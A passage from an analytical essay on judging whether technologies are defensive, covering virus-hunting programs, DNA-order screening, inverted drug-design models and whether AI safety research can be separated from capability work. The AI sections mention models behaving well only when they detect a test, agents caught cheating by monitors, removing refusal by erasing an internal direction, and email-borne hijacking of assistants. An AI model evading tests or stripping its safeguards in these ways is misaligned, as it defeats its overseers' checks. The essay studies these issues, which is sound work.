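Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, went further, saying in U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* that such programs have no practical civilian benefit. The remdesivir research and PREDICT's training of laboratory staff make that an overstatement. But USAID could have paid for the training without hunting for unknown viruses. It was already funding a separate project, STOP Spillover, to reduce the spread of known animal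 viruses to people.

### How DEEP VZN ended

USAID launched DEEP VZN in October 2021. BMJ Group reported that in December two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the agency's head, Samantha Power, to shut it down because it might accidentally start a pandemic. Power later promised a review. In July 2023 the agency told Senate staff that the program was over, and the public found out in September.

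USAID gave little explanation. It told BMJ Group that the decision reflected the relative risks and impact of its programs. According to another statement in DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety*, finding unknown viruses before they reach people was not a priority at the time. Politics also played a part, since Senator James Risch said in Vote Smart's *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that he had held up all of the program's funding.

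In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped a network that collected animal-borne viruses and had a planned budget of $82 million. In its stop-work order, the agency called the research unsafe for Americans but, according to an article reposted by SafetyNews, did not explain what the risks were.

The critics of DEEP VZN classified it in advance. The program's plan to identify dangerous viruses and publish the results was public in May 2021, in its call for applications. Within months, White House officials and USAID had reached opposite conclusions from that plan. We can't tell from later events who was right, because the program ended before it could produce most of its list of dangerous viruses.

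### Danger inside the laboratory

Research on dangerous pathogens can also do harm even if the results are never published. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In the Beijing outbreak of 2004, it spread to several other people, one of whom died. The origin of Covid remains unproven.

A trusted employee can also misuse the material. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the letters. Ivins had helped the FBI examine the evidence early in the investigation.

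Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but could not prove where the spores came from.

If the FBI was right, the anthrax attacks came from a laboratory whose purpose was entirely defensive. The Justice Department suggested that Ivins wanted to save a failing vaccine program by making people afraid of anthrax. The government responded by expanding biodefense research, and by 2008 nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Much of that research was worthwhile, but it also gave many more people the access that Ivins had.

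### Testing the screens on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This screening is defensive in much the same way as a lock. Sandberg argued that it would have to go beyond checking orders against a blacklist, and an October 2025 study in *Science* supported that view.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, in a project led by Microsoft, used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. Some screening programs missed many of them. The researchers told the software suppliers before publishing, and updated programs caught an average of 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful.

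The study improved a defense, but an attacker could use its data to learn what the screens miss. The researchers therefore published their general findings and left the sensitive data and some of the code with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva. IBBIS reviews each request for access and applies stricter rules to the more hazardous material. This makes it harder for outside scientists to check the results, but the suppliers who needed the data to repair their software could still get them.

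USAID could have considered a similar arrangement for DEEP VZN, giving the names of the most dangerous viruses only to approved vaccine developers. That would have addressed much of Esvelt's objection to publishing them. It would have protected less against misuse by insiders, since a scientist with Ivins's record would probably have been approved.

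## Which reversals could have been foreseen?

Defensive technologies tend to go wrong in one of six ways. An assessor who has the plans can often tell which one is a risk, but can seldom tell whether it will happen or how much harm it would do.

### Six kinds of reversal

| What goes wrong | Example | Visible in the plans | Not visible in the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers copy the tool | Cobalt Strike | It does an intruder's work, and software is easy to copy | How many criminals will choose it |
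| Someone inverts a component | A model that steers drug designers away from toxic molecules | It can recognize what is harmful | Whether anyone will reverse it |
| A shield makes attack safer | Missile defense of cities | How many surviving warheads it could stop | Whether a crisis comes, and how the rival reacts |
| The operator changes the purpose | TraceTogether | Whether anyone can search the records | Who will want to, and why |
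| Research yields hazardous knowledge | Ranking viruses by pandemic risk | The results include a list of dangerous viruses | Whether anyone will use the list |
| Protection invites more risk-taking | Neck restraints in racing cars | Whether users can trade safety for speed | How far they will go |

Reversals through copying, inversion or hazardous knowledge are the easiest to foresee, because whatever helps the defender would help an attacker almost as directly. An assessor can check for this by asking what a thief could do with the finished product. A stolen copy of Cobalt Strike would work as well as a purchased one, while a stolen seat belt would pose no threat to anyone.

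Whether owners repurpose a defensive technology, or use its protection to attack others, depends on politics. A camera network that runs for thirty years will probably outlast several governments, and nobody can predict which of them will be bad. But an assessor can ask what the worst plausible owner could do with the network, and engineers can answer most of that question.

### Turning a safety score around

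In 2021, the organizers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how people could misuse such software. The company's model proposed new molecules and penalized those it predicted would be toxic. To prepare for the talk, the researchers made the model favor predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us," although they had spent decades using computers to improve health.

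Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in drug design, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model and how many candidates it then produces, but not that the candidates are poisonous. Existing chemical weapons are already deadly, and an attacker would still have to make any new substance. The researchers were worried about that step too, because companies that make chemicals to order faced few checks.

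An assessor could have foreseen this reversal from a one-sentence description of the software. If a program recognizes danger in order to avoid it, someone can usually invert it to look for danger. How much this matters depends on what the inverted program can find. An inverted smoke alarm would identify rooms without smoke, which is no use to an arsonist. A spam filter is more open to misuse, since a spammer can keep rewriting a message until the filter accepts it. A program that searches among millions of possible molecules is more worrying still, because nobody could examine that many by hand.

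The researchers missed the danger because nobody had asked them to look for it. For this kind of reversal, a routine question on the application form may help a funder more than a panel of forecasters would.

### When people feel safer

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which canceled much of the benefit. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, or risk compensation. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a summary of a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Head and neck restraints had almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race had increased.

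The racing drivers were still much safer overall, and riskier driving can't easily cancel a safety device's whole benefit. American regulators estimate that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. Belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to lose that benefit (1/0.55 ≈ 1.82). If they crashed 10% more often, their own risk would still fall by about 40%, but pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, would face 10% more crashes. An assessor should therefore ask who gets the protection and who faces the extra risk.

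Risk compensation may also be less common than its fame suggests. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* argues that tests of it usually give ambiguous results or contradict it. In one of the article's examples, about half of the American states repealed or weakened their motorcycle helmet laws after 1976. If helmets made riders reckless, these changes should have made riders more careful, but by 1980 motorcyclist deaths had risen by about half, much faster than the number of motorcycles.

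A reply to the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* suggests checking whether fear was holding people back before they were better protected, because only then can they compensate for the protection. If they were already going as fast as they could, making them safer is simply good. This also explains why shields between rival governments are more troubling than seat belts, since a shield reduces the fear of retaliation.

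### The tests against five cases

Below are the results of applying the tests from the study of war, and the newer tests, to one technology from each field. "Yes" means an assessor at the design stage would have counted the technology as defensive on that test.

| Test | Missile shield over cities | Penetration-testing software | Public encryption | Plate-reader network | Wastewater sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
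| Cannot attack anyone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costs attackers more than defenders | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Favors defense when either side may attack | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Does not reward striking first | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preserves the status quo | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Protects better than it destroys | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
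| Does not concentrate power | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if samples mix many people |
| Reduces a named risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened | Russia built weapons to evade it before any large shield existed | Criminals copied it; net effect unknown | Commerce came to depend on it; criminals use it too | Agencies searched it for new purposes | It found measles; no known reversal so far |

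Every technology passes the test of reducing a named risk, because a sponsor can choose the risk. The compound balance, which covers cases where either side may attack, rarely produces a result outside war. The other tests are more informative, but each misses at least one case. Only the capability test clearly flags penetration-testing software, and only Buterin's condition about power flags plate readers.

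If the last column were about ranking dangerous viruses instead of wastewater sequencing, only one or two verdicts would change. A list of viruses cannot be used to invade a country or to give power to a central authority. None of the eight tests directly covers what an outsider could learn from the results, so an assessor would have to add that separately.

A rule of rejecting any technology that fails a single test would have rejected the three that reversed and accepted the other two. But anyone who fills in such a table today already knows the outcomes, which weakens this result as evidence for the rule. The rule would also reject many good technologies. Iron Dome, for example, fails the cost test because its interceptors cost far more than the rockets they destroy. If each of eight tests wrongly failed 10% of good technologies, and the errors were independent, 57% of good technologies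 would fail at least one test (1 − 0.9⁸).

### When foresight is easier

Sandberg suggests three conditions that make it easier to anticipate a technology's effects: the risk follows from a defining feature, the technology improves in small steps, or its spread is slow or controlled. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Small steps help because people have seen what the previous version did. Anyone who had followed earlier language software could expect better versions to write more convincing scams. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to learn how people died in them and add protection.

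Governments have sometimes acted on such foresight. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, and the ban took effect in 1998. The Red Cross said it was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had prohibited a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. The harm was easy to foresee, since blinding people was the weapon's purpose. Sandberg notes that lasers for dazzling people, or for blinding sensors, may partly get around the ban.

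Sandberg's conditions also help explain two famous failures. Hiram Maxim, who said the machine gun would make war impossible, easily foresaw that it would be deadly, because its defining feature was its rate of fire. He misjudged how governments would respond. The Soviet censors who approved Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on radar for publication had a harder task. Ufimtsev had worked out how radio waves scatter from edges and surfaces, but aircraft designers could not apply the theory to a whole airplane until computers improved in the 1970s. The work was not a small improvement to an existing weapon, and nobody could control its spread after publication. The censors could not have learned from Sandberg's conditions what the theory was good for, but they would have had reason to distrust a confident verdict.

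These conditions are generalizations from examples, and Sandberg does not measure how often they hold. They also work better for physical effects than for political ones. An assessor using them would probably have foreseen the danger in ranking viruses but missed the police search of a health database, which was unrelated to the defining feature of contact tracing.

### How often old forecasts were right

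Researchers have scored many old technology forecasts, but mostly on whether the technology arrived, not whether it did good. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about protection scored 0.67.

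The result depends heavily on the scoring. The success rate is 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counts as a success, and 89% if the technology only has to be a promising area of research. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Those unpredicted technologies matter a great deal to a defender, who may lose to an unexpected weapon despite preparing well for all the expected ones.

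An older set of forecasts did worse. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a later panel of eight experts judged about 45% of them accurate, and argues that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95%. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), by the panel's organizer, Richard Albright, reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than for the rest. The four worst-rated forecasts included cheap and reasonably effective missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, which was the aim of Project Plowshare.

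Timing is especially hard to predict. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that quantitative methods and shorter horizons produced more accurate forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. This is a problem for differential technology development, which depends on knowing which of two technologies will come first.

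Even a respectable hit rate does not always beat guessing by much. Kott and Perconti mention a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care over thirty years. Forecasters expected half of them to happen and were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone who flipped a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

Classifying a technology as defensive requires forecasting the threat, whether the protection will work by a given date, and how opponents will respond. If an assessor has a 76% chance of getting each forecast right, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 44% of the time. The classification could still be correct by luck, or because one of the forecasts hardly matters. For example, the response of opponents hardly matters for a wastewater test that is of little use to them.

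### Warnings and false alarms

Studies of health warnings are closer to the problem, because they check whether judgments about harm were correct. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, so someone who believed every warning would have been right 58% of the time.

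Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. Anyone can check a warning's source on the day it appears, so this pattern could help identify valid warnings early. But Mazur found the pattern in the same 31 cases that it explains, and it would have counted against Rachel Carson, who wrote about pesticides as a journalist and was right about the damage DDT did to wildlife.

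Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease, and the swine flu that prompted mass vaccination in the United States in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

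The count of four is low partly because a case qualified only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that it was harmless. The requirement that someone must have taken preventive action is criticised in a commentary published by Cambridge Network, and the objection has some force. The mistaken claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents away from a protective technology, but it does not count as a false alarm under this definition because no regulator acted on it. Still, the critics of regulation had picked these cases themselves, and real risks outnumbered confirmed false alarms by about seven to one.

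### The reversals people remember

Collections of famous cases exaggerate how often defensive technologies reverse, because a reversal makes a better story. Suppose 1,000 technologies start out as defensive and 50 of them reverse. If historians write about 40% of the reversals but only 2% of the successes, readers will find 20 reversals and 19 successes, a reversal rate of about half instead of the true 5%.

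Seat belts are a successful defensive technology that few people study as one. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and by official estimates belts now save around 15,000 lives a year in the United States. Ventilation is another example. It protects people from most airborne diseases, whether or not anyone has identified them, but badly maintained systems can do harm. In 1976 the ventilation system in a Philadelphia hotel probably spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, and about 30 people died.

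Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. That success also made a smallpox attack more dangerous, because governments stopped vaccinating the public once the disease was gone, and more and more people had no immunity. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon. An assessor could have foreseen the loss of immunity and still recommended the vaccine without hesitation.

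These successes fit the conditions Sandberg takes from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson's work on when technology can solve a social problem. The technology should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it worked, and research should improve a method that already exists. A seat belt meets all three conditions, but surveillance fails the second because a government may count a smaller protest movement as a success.

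Success can also be hard to judge in categories that look safe. Nielsen gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear example of technology that reduces risk, and most of them probably do. But builders long used asbestos for fireproofing, and the World Health Organization estimates that exposure to it at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. British factory inspectors had reported its danger to workers by 1898. The harm was a side effect of the protection, not the work of an attacker who copied or inverted it, and people could have noticed the danger much earlier.

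Nielsen calls for more historical surveys of which technologies had surprising consequences. To avoid the selection problem, researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. They could, for instance, follow every project that a defense agency funded as protective in 1970. Until someone does this, nobody can say what share of defensive technologies reverse.

### Does the balance change at all?

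Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that large shifts toward attack or defense are uncommon, even after technological revolutions. If so, most forecasts of such a shift may be wrong for that reason alone. The share of people who die in war varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome also fell about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

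Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must defend themselves too. An invader has to hold captured land, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that helps with attack or defense may not change who wins. If this is right, the best default guess is that a new technology will make little lasting difference to the balance, and a builder who promises a large shift toward defense should have to give strong evidence.

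In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that war deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance, because strong defenses can make wars longer and bloodier, as they did in the First World War. O'Keefe proposes looking at territory instead, and notes that just four countries now control about 30% of the world's land. This suggests conquerors have a long-run advantage, though countries also grow by purchase and settlement.

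O'Keefe also finds that the worst wars have become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. A commenter offers another explanation, that wars now involve more of the planet at once. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it hardly affected the global death rate.

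Tabarrok's explanation is weakest for attackers who have little to defend, such as a lone terrorist or, in O'Keefe's example, an AI system that could survive in air people can't breathe. The scarcity of biological attacks so far is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of going twenty years without one.

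A later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, explains the apparent stability by substitution. When the price of oil doubles, manufacturers who can switch to vegetable oil pay less than double. People threatened by a new weapon can likewise change what they do. An assassin shot President McKinley in 1901 as he shook hands with the public, and later presidents relied on guards, armored cars and metal detectors. These measures offset much of the advantage that better guns gave assassins, but the public lost easy access to the president.

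Substitution also takes time. Cannon gave attackers the advantage for about 75 years after 1450, until engineers developed low, thick fortresses that could withstand the guns. These fortresses did not restore the independence of towns that had already lost it.

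## Can AI safety research be separated from work that makes AI more capable?

Some AI safety research can be separated from work that makes AI more capable, but the label "safety research" is weak evidence that a particular project can be. Safety research is the protective technology that AI laboratories produce themselves. It aims to make models honest, hard to misuse and inclined to do what people intend, which is usually called alignment. Customers want most of these things too, so a safety method can also improve the product and bring in money for building stronger models.

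### Training on human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the first model is then trained to get high scores from the second. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula. Christiano worked on this as alignment research, and Filan (2021) notes that he eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

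RLHF also made language models much more useful. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

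Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), but a commenter there argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The commenter guessed that these effects did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. The commenter probably gives RLHF too much credit. ChatGPT had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, and OpenAI had been selling RLHF-trained models since January 2022 without causing a sensation, so the free and simple chat page must explain part of ChatGPT's success.

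A more charitable reading is that RLHF changed little because something similar would have happened anyway. Christiano argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers written by people, works nearly as well. According to another comment, John Schulman's team at OpenAI deserves the credit for ChatGPT and would probably have built something equally good without the alignment researchers. Christiano still doesn't count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

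The two sides mostly disagree about how long the delay would have been, which can't be tested because we can't observe how 2022 would have gone otherwise. Nielsen and others think some alignment work has plausibly sped up superintelligence and may have done harm overall. An assessor in 2017 could not have predicted a race between Google and Microsoft, but could have predicted that RLHF would be commercially valuable, since it trains a machine to produce what people, including customers, prefer.

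### The first statistical test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such questions by measurement in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as mathematics and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Each model's value on that combination was its capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

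Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking using a Spearman correlation. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in that first and second are swapped, and fourth and fifth are swapped, the correlation is 80%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

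| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as one is accurate | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
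| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, and whether a benchmark did so could depend on the formula used to score it. If one model is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time, both express their uncertainty perfectly. But a common measure called the Brier score rates the first model better (0.09 versus 0.24, where lower is better) because it also rewards accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for the calibration error in the table.

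Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmark scores will correlate with capability. Scores on older robustness tests, which reword questions or add typing errors, correlated with capability, but scores on jailbreak tests did not, although much the same arguments applied to both. They relied on examples, and could have tested their conclusion more strongly by asking researchers to predict the correlations beforehand and counting how many they got right.

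If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities, stronger models will probably do better on it anyway, so funding work on it specifically may add little. The correlation does not mean that research on the property being measured makes models stronger. Children's reading ability correlates with their height, for example, because both increase with age, and reading lessons have no effect on height.

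### What later studies changed

A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding with results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks on the same topic. For privacy and unsafe behavior the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. The findings on bias are less reassuring than those of Ren and colleagues, who found mostly low correlations with capability. Companies releasing a commercial model often report only one bias result, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, which behaved more like a test of reasoning than of bias.

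Better-designed benchmarks can measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks what a model believes and then whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a tendency to behave safely.

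*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and found that the safety benchmarks independent of capability were also mostly independent of one another, except for the jailbreak tests. These benchmarks therefore don't measure a single property called safety, and a project can make a model harder to trick without making it more honest.

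These correlations can depend on which models are tested and which score is used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that models identified correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a knowledge test across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. R-Judge's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with the same knowledge test across those 20 models, so a researcher could make R-Judge look separate from capability or related to it by choosing which score to report. The official score is also a doubtful measure of safety, since a program that called every record unsafe would have scored higher than five of 21 real models.

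### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, such as which internal signals accompany a lie. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no established benchmarks. Kapelko (2026) reports in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that there is still no accepted test for which interpretability work favors safety.

Findings from safety research can also be used to remove safeguards or build new models. In 2024 researchers found that a single direction in the internal activity of 13 open chat models largely controlled whether they refused a request. This finding helps explain how refusal works, but it lets anyone with a copy of such a model erase the direction, and hobbyists soon published models that no longer refused. Interpretability can also help people build new models. The 2022 paper "Hungry Hungry Hippos" tested H3, an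 alternative to the standard language model design, on a task taken from interpretability research on how models continue repeated patterns.

A finished tool is easier to assess than a whole field of research. *SEDATE* (2026) describes a method that makes models safer by acting on a core set of neurons, and compares seven models with and without the change on five unrelated capability benchmarks. This comparison can show whether the change made the models more or less capable. Finding out whether an attacker could make a model less safe by pushing the same neurons the other way would require a separate test.

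### Resistance to manipulation

Robustness, or resistance to manipulation by users, looks more separable from capability on the statistical test. In the data from Ren and colleagues, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced the agents' vulnerability much more than one would expect from general gains in capability. This suggests that a laboratory can make a model harder to trick without making it more capable.

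Robustness protects whoever gives the model its instructions, even a dictator who uses the model to monitor citizens. The correlation between robustness and capability does not show who gives those instructions.

Safety research also makes AI easier to sell. Suppose an AI office assistant reads 200 emails a day, and one email in 1,000 hijacks it. The assistant would be hijacked about every five days, so few companies would buy it. If researchers cut the rate to one in a million, it would be hijacked about once every 14 years, making it a plausible product even though its capability score hadn't changed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that alignment problems may hold back capability development, because people can't make good use of systems they can't control.

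### Automated safety research

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept improving their benchmark scores. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

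The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven problems for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. However, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitors caught cheating.

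Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This is a sensible check for damage, but it would not exclude a method that raised those scores. The research system itself is even harder to classify as purely defensive, because it improves scores on whatever benchmarks its operators choose. To use it to improve mathematical ability instead of reducing deception, an operator would mainly have to change the benchmarks.

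Automation may benefit capability research more than safety research because capability results are easier to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on safety questions whose answers are hard to judge, automated research could look convincing and still contain unnoticed errors. Developers would then trust a model they should not.

Automation also strengthens the old argument that AI should be made more capable because safety researchers need it for their work. Nielsen accepts that researchers need more capable models to align a company's own systems, but thinks those models would be destabilizing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If each generation of models stays at the frontier for six months instead of twelve, researchers have half as long to study it. This objection is weaker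 if automated researchers can do more in six months than people could in twelve, but only for problems where someone can check the results.

### Judging a project by its relative effect

Since few projects affect only safety, Ren and colleagues propose judging research by whether it improves safety more than it improves other properties. A rule against any gain in capability would exclude too much research. Safety methods protect people only if developers adopt them, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt methods that reduce capability only slightly.

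Relative effect has to include how much people use the system. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 2% of conversations. If a new method cuts this to 1% but makes the chatbot so much more useful that people have three times as many conversations, the number of harmful answers rises by half.

Kapelko turns the idea into a rule for a proposed body that would arrange cooperation between AI laboratories, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment research. A share ρ of that spending leaks into capability. In simplified form, the fund can win its race against capability only if

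ρ < a / (a + b),

where a is how strongly a dollar spent on safety helps and b is how strongly a leaked dollar hurts. If safety spending is three times as powerful, the fund can tolerate a leak of up to 75%. If leaked money is three times as powerful, the limit is 25%, and above it a bigger budget doesn't help. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects with a measured ρ safely below the limit.

The weak point is Kapelko's measurement of ρ, which uses a correlation from Ren and colleagues that describes how existing models rank, not where a grant's money goes. TruthfulQA's 81% correlation does not mean that 81 cents of every dollar spent on truthfulness would go toward improving capability.

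A more direct way to measure a safety method's effect on capability is to train the same model with and without it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines a method's capability cost as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. A negative value would mean that the method also makes the model more capable. The result applies only to the method, risk and test used, so the measure is more useful for assessing a single project than a whole field.

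### Can anyone measure the effect early enough?

Researchers can measure a benchmark correlation or test a method on a small model before spending much money. Desai and colleagues needed only about 1,050 hours on an advanced AI chip for their whole study, which costs a few thousand dollars to rent. Such early tests help answer the objection that the effects that matter appear only years later, once companies have built products on the research.

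RLHF provides evidence for both sides. When OpenAI tested it on GPT-3, scores fell on several standard benchmarks, including some for reading comprehension and translation. An assessor who relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that RLHF reduced capability. Asking people which answers they preferred gave a much better warning of the capability gain. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI found that people preferred summaries from a small model trained with human feedback to those from a model about ten times its size trained without it. This inexpensive comparison measured what customers would pay for.

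No early test of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would have shown what it led to. Developers use RLHF after a model's initial training, and Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied at that stage. Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning then to improve mathematics and programming, and their experience with RLHF probably helped.

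Safety gains are harder to measure early than capability gains. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that capability researchers demonstrate what a system can do, whereas safety researchers need evidence of what nobody can make it do. A single success is enough to prove an ability, but a system that has withstood a thousand attacks may still fail the next one. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a model may behave well only during tests. A large capability gain in an early test is therefore fairly good evidence that a project is not purely protective, but finding only a safety gain is much weaker evidence that the project is purely protective.

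## Can funders use the distinction?

Funders can act on imperfect evidence that a technology is defensive, as long as a mistake would not do much more harm than a success would do good. Let p be the chance that the technology is defensive, B the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it is not. Leaving aside the cost of the grant, funding the project is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)H,

which means that p must exceed H/(B + H). If H is three times B, p must be above 0.75. If H is nine times B, p must be above 0.9.

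Suppose 70 of every 100 proposals are defensive, and a review passes 80% of those and 30% of the others. It then passes 56 defensive projects and 9 others, so a project that passes has a 56/65, or 0.86, chance of being defensive. That is good enough when H is three times B, but not when H is nine times B. A second, independent review raises the chance to 0.94:

| Reviews a project must pass | Defensive projects funded | Other projects funded | p | Net benefit if H = 3B | Net benefit if H = 9B |
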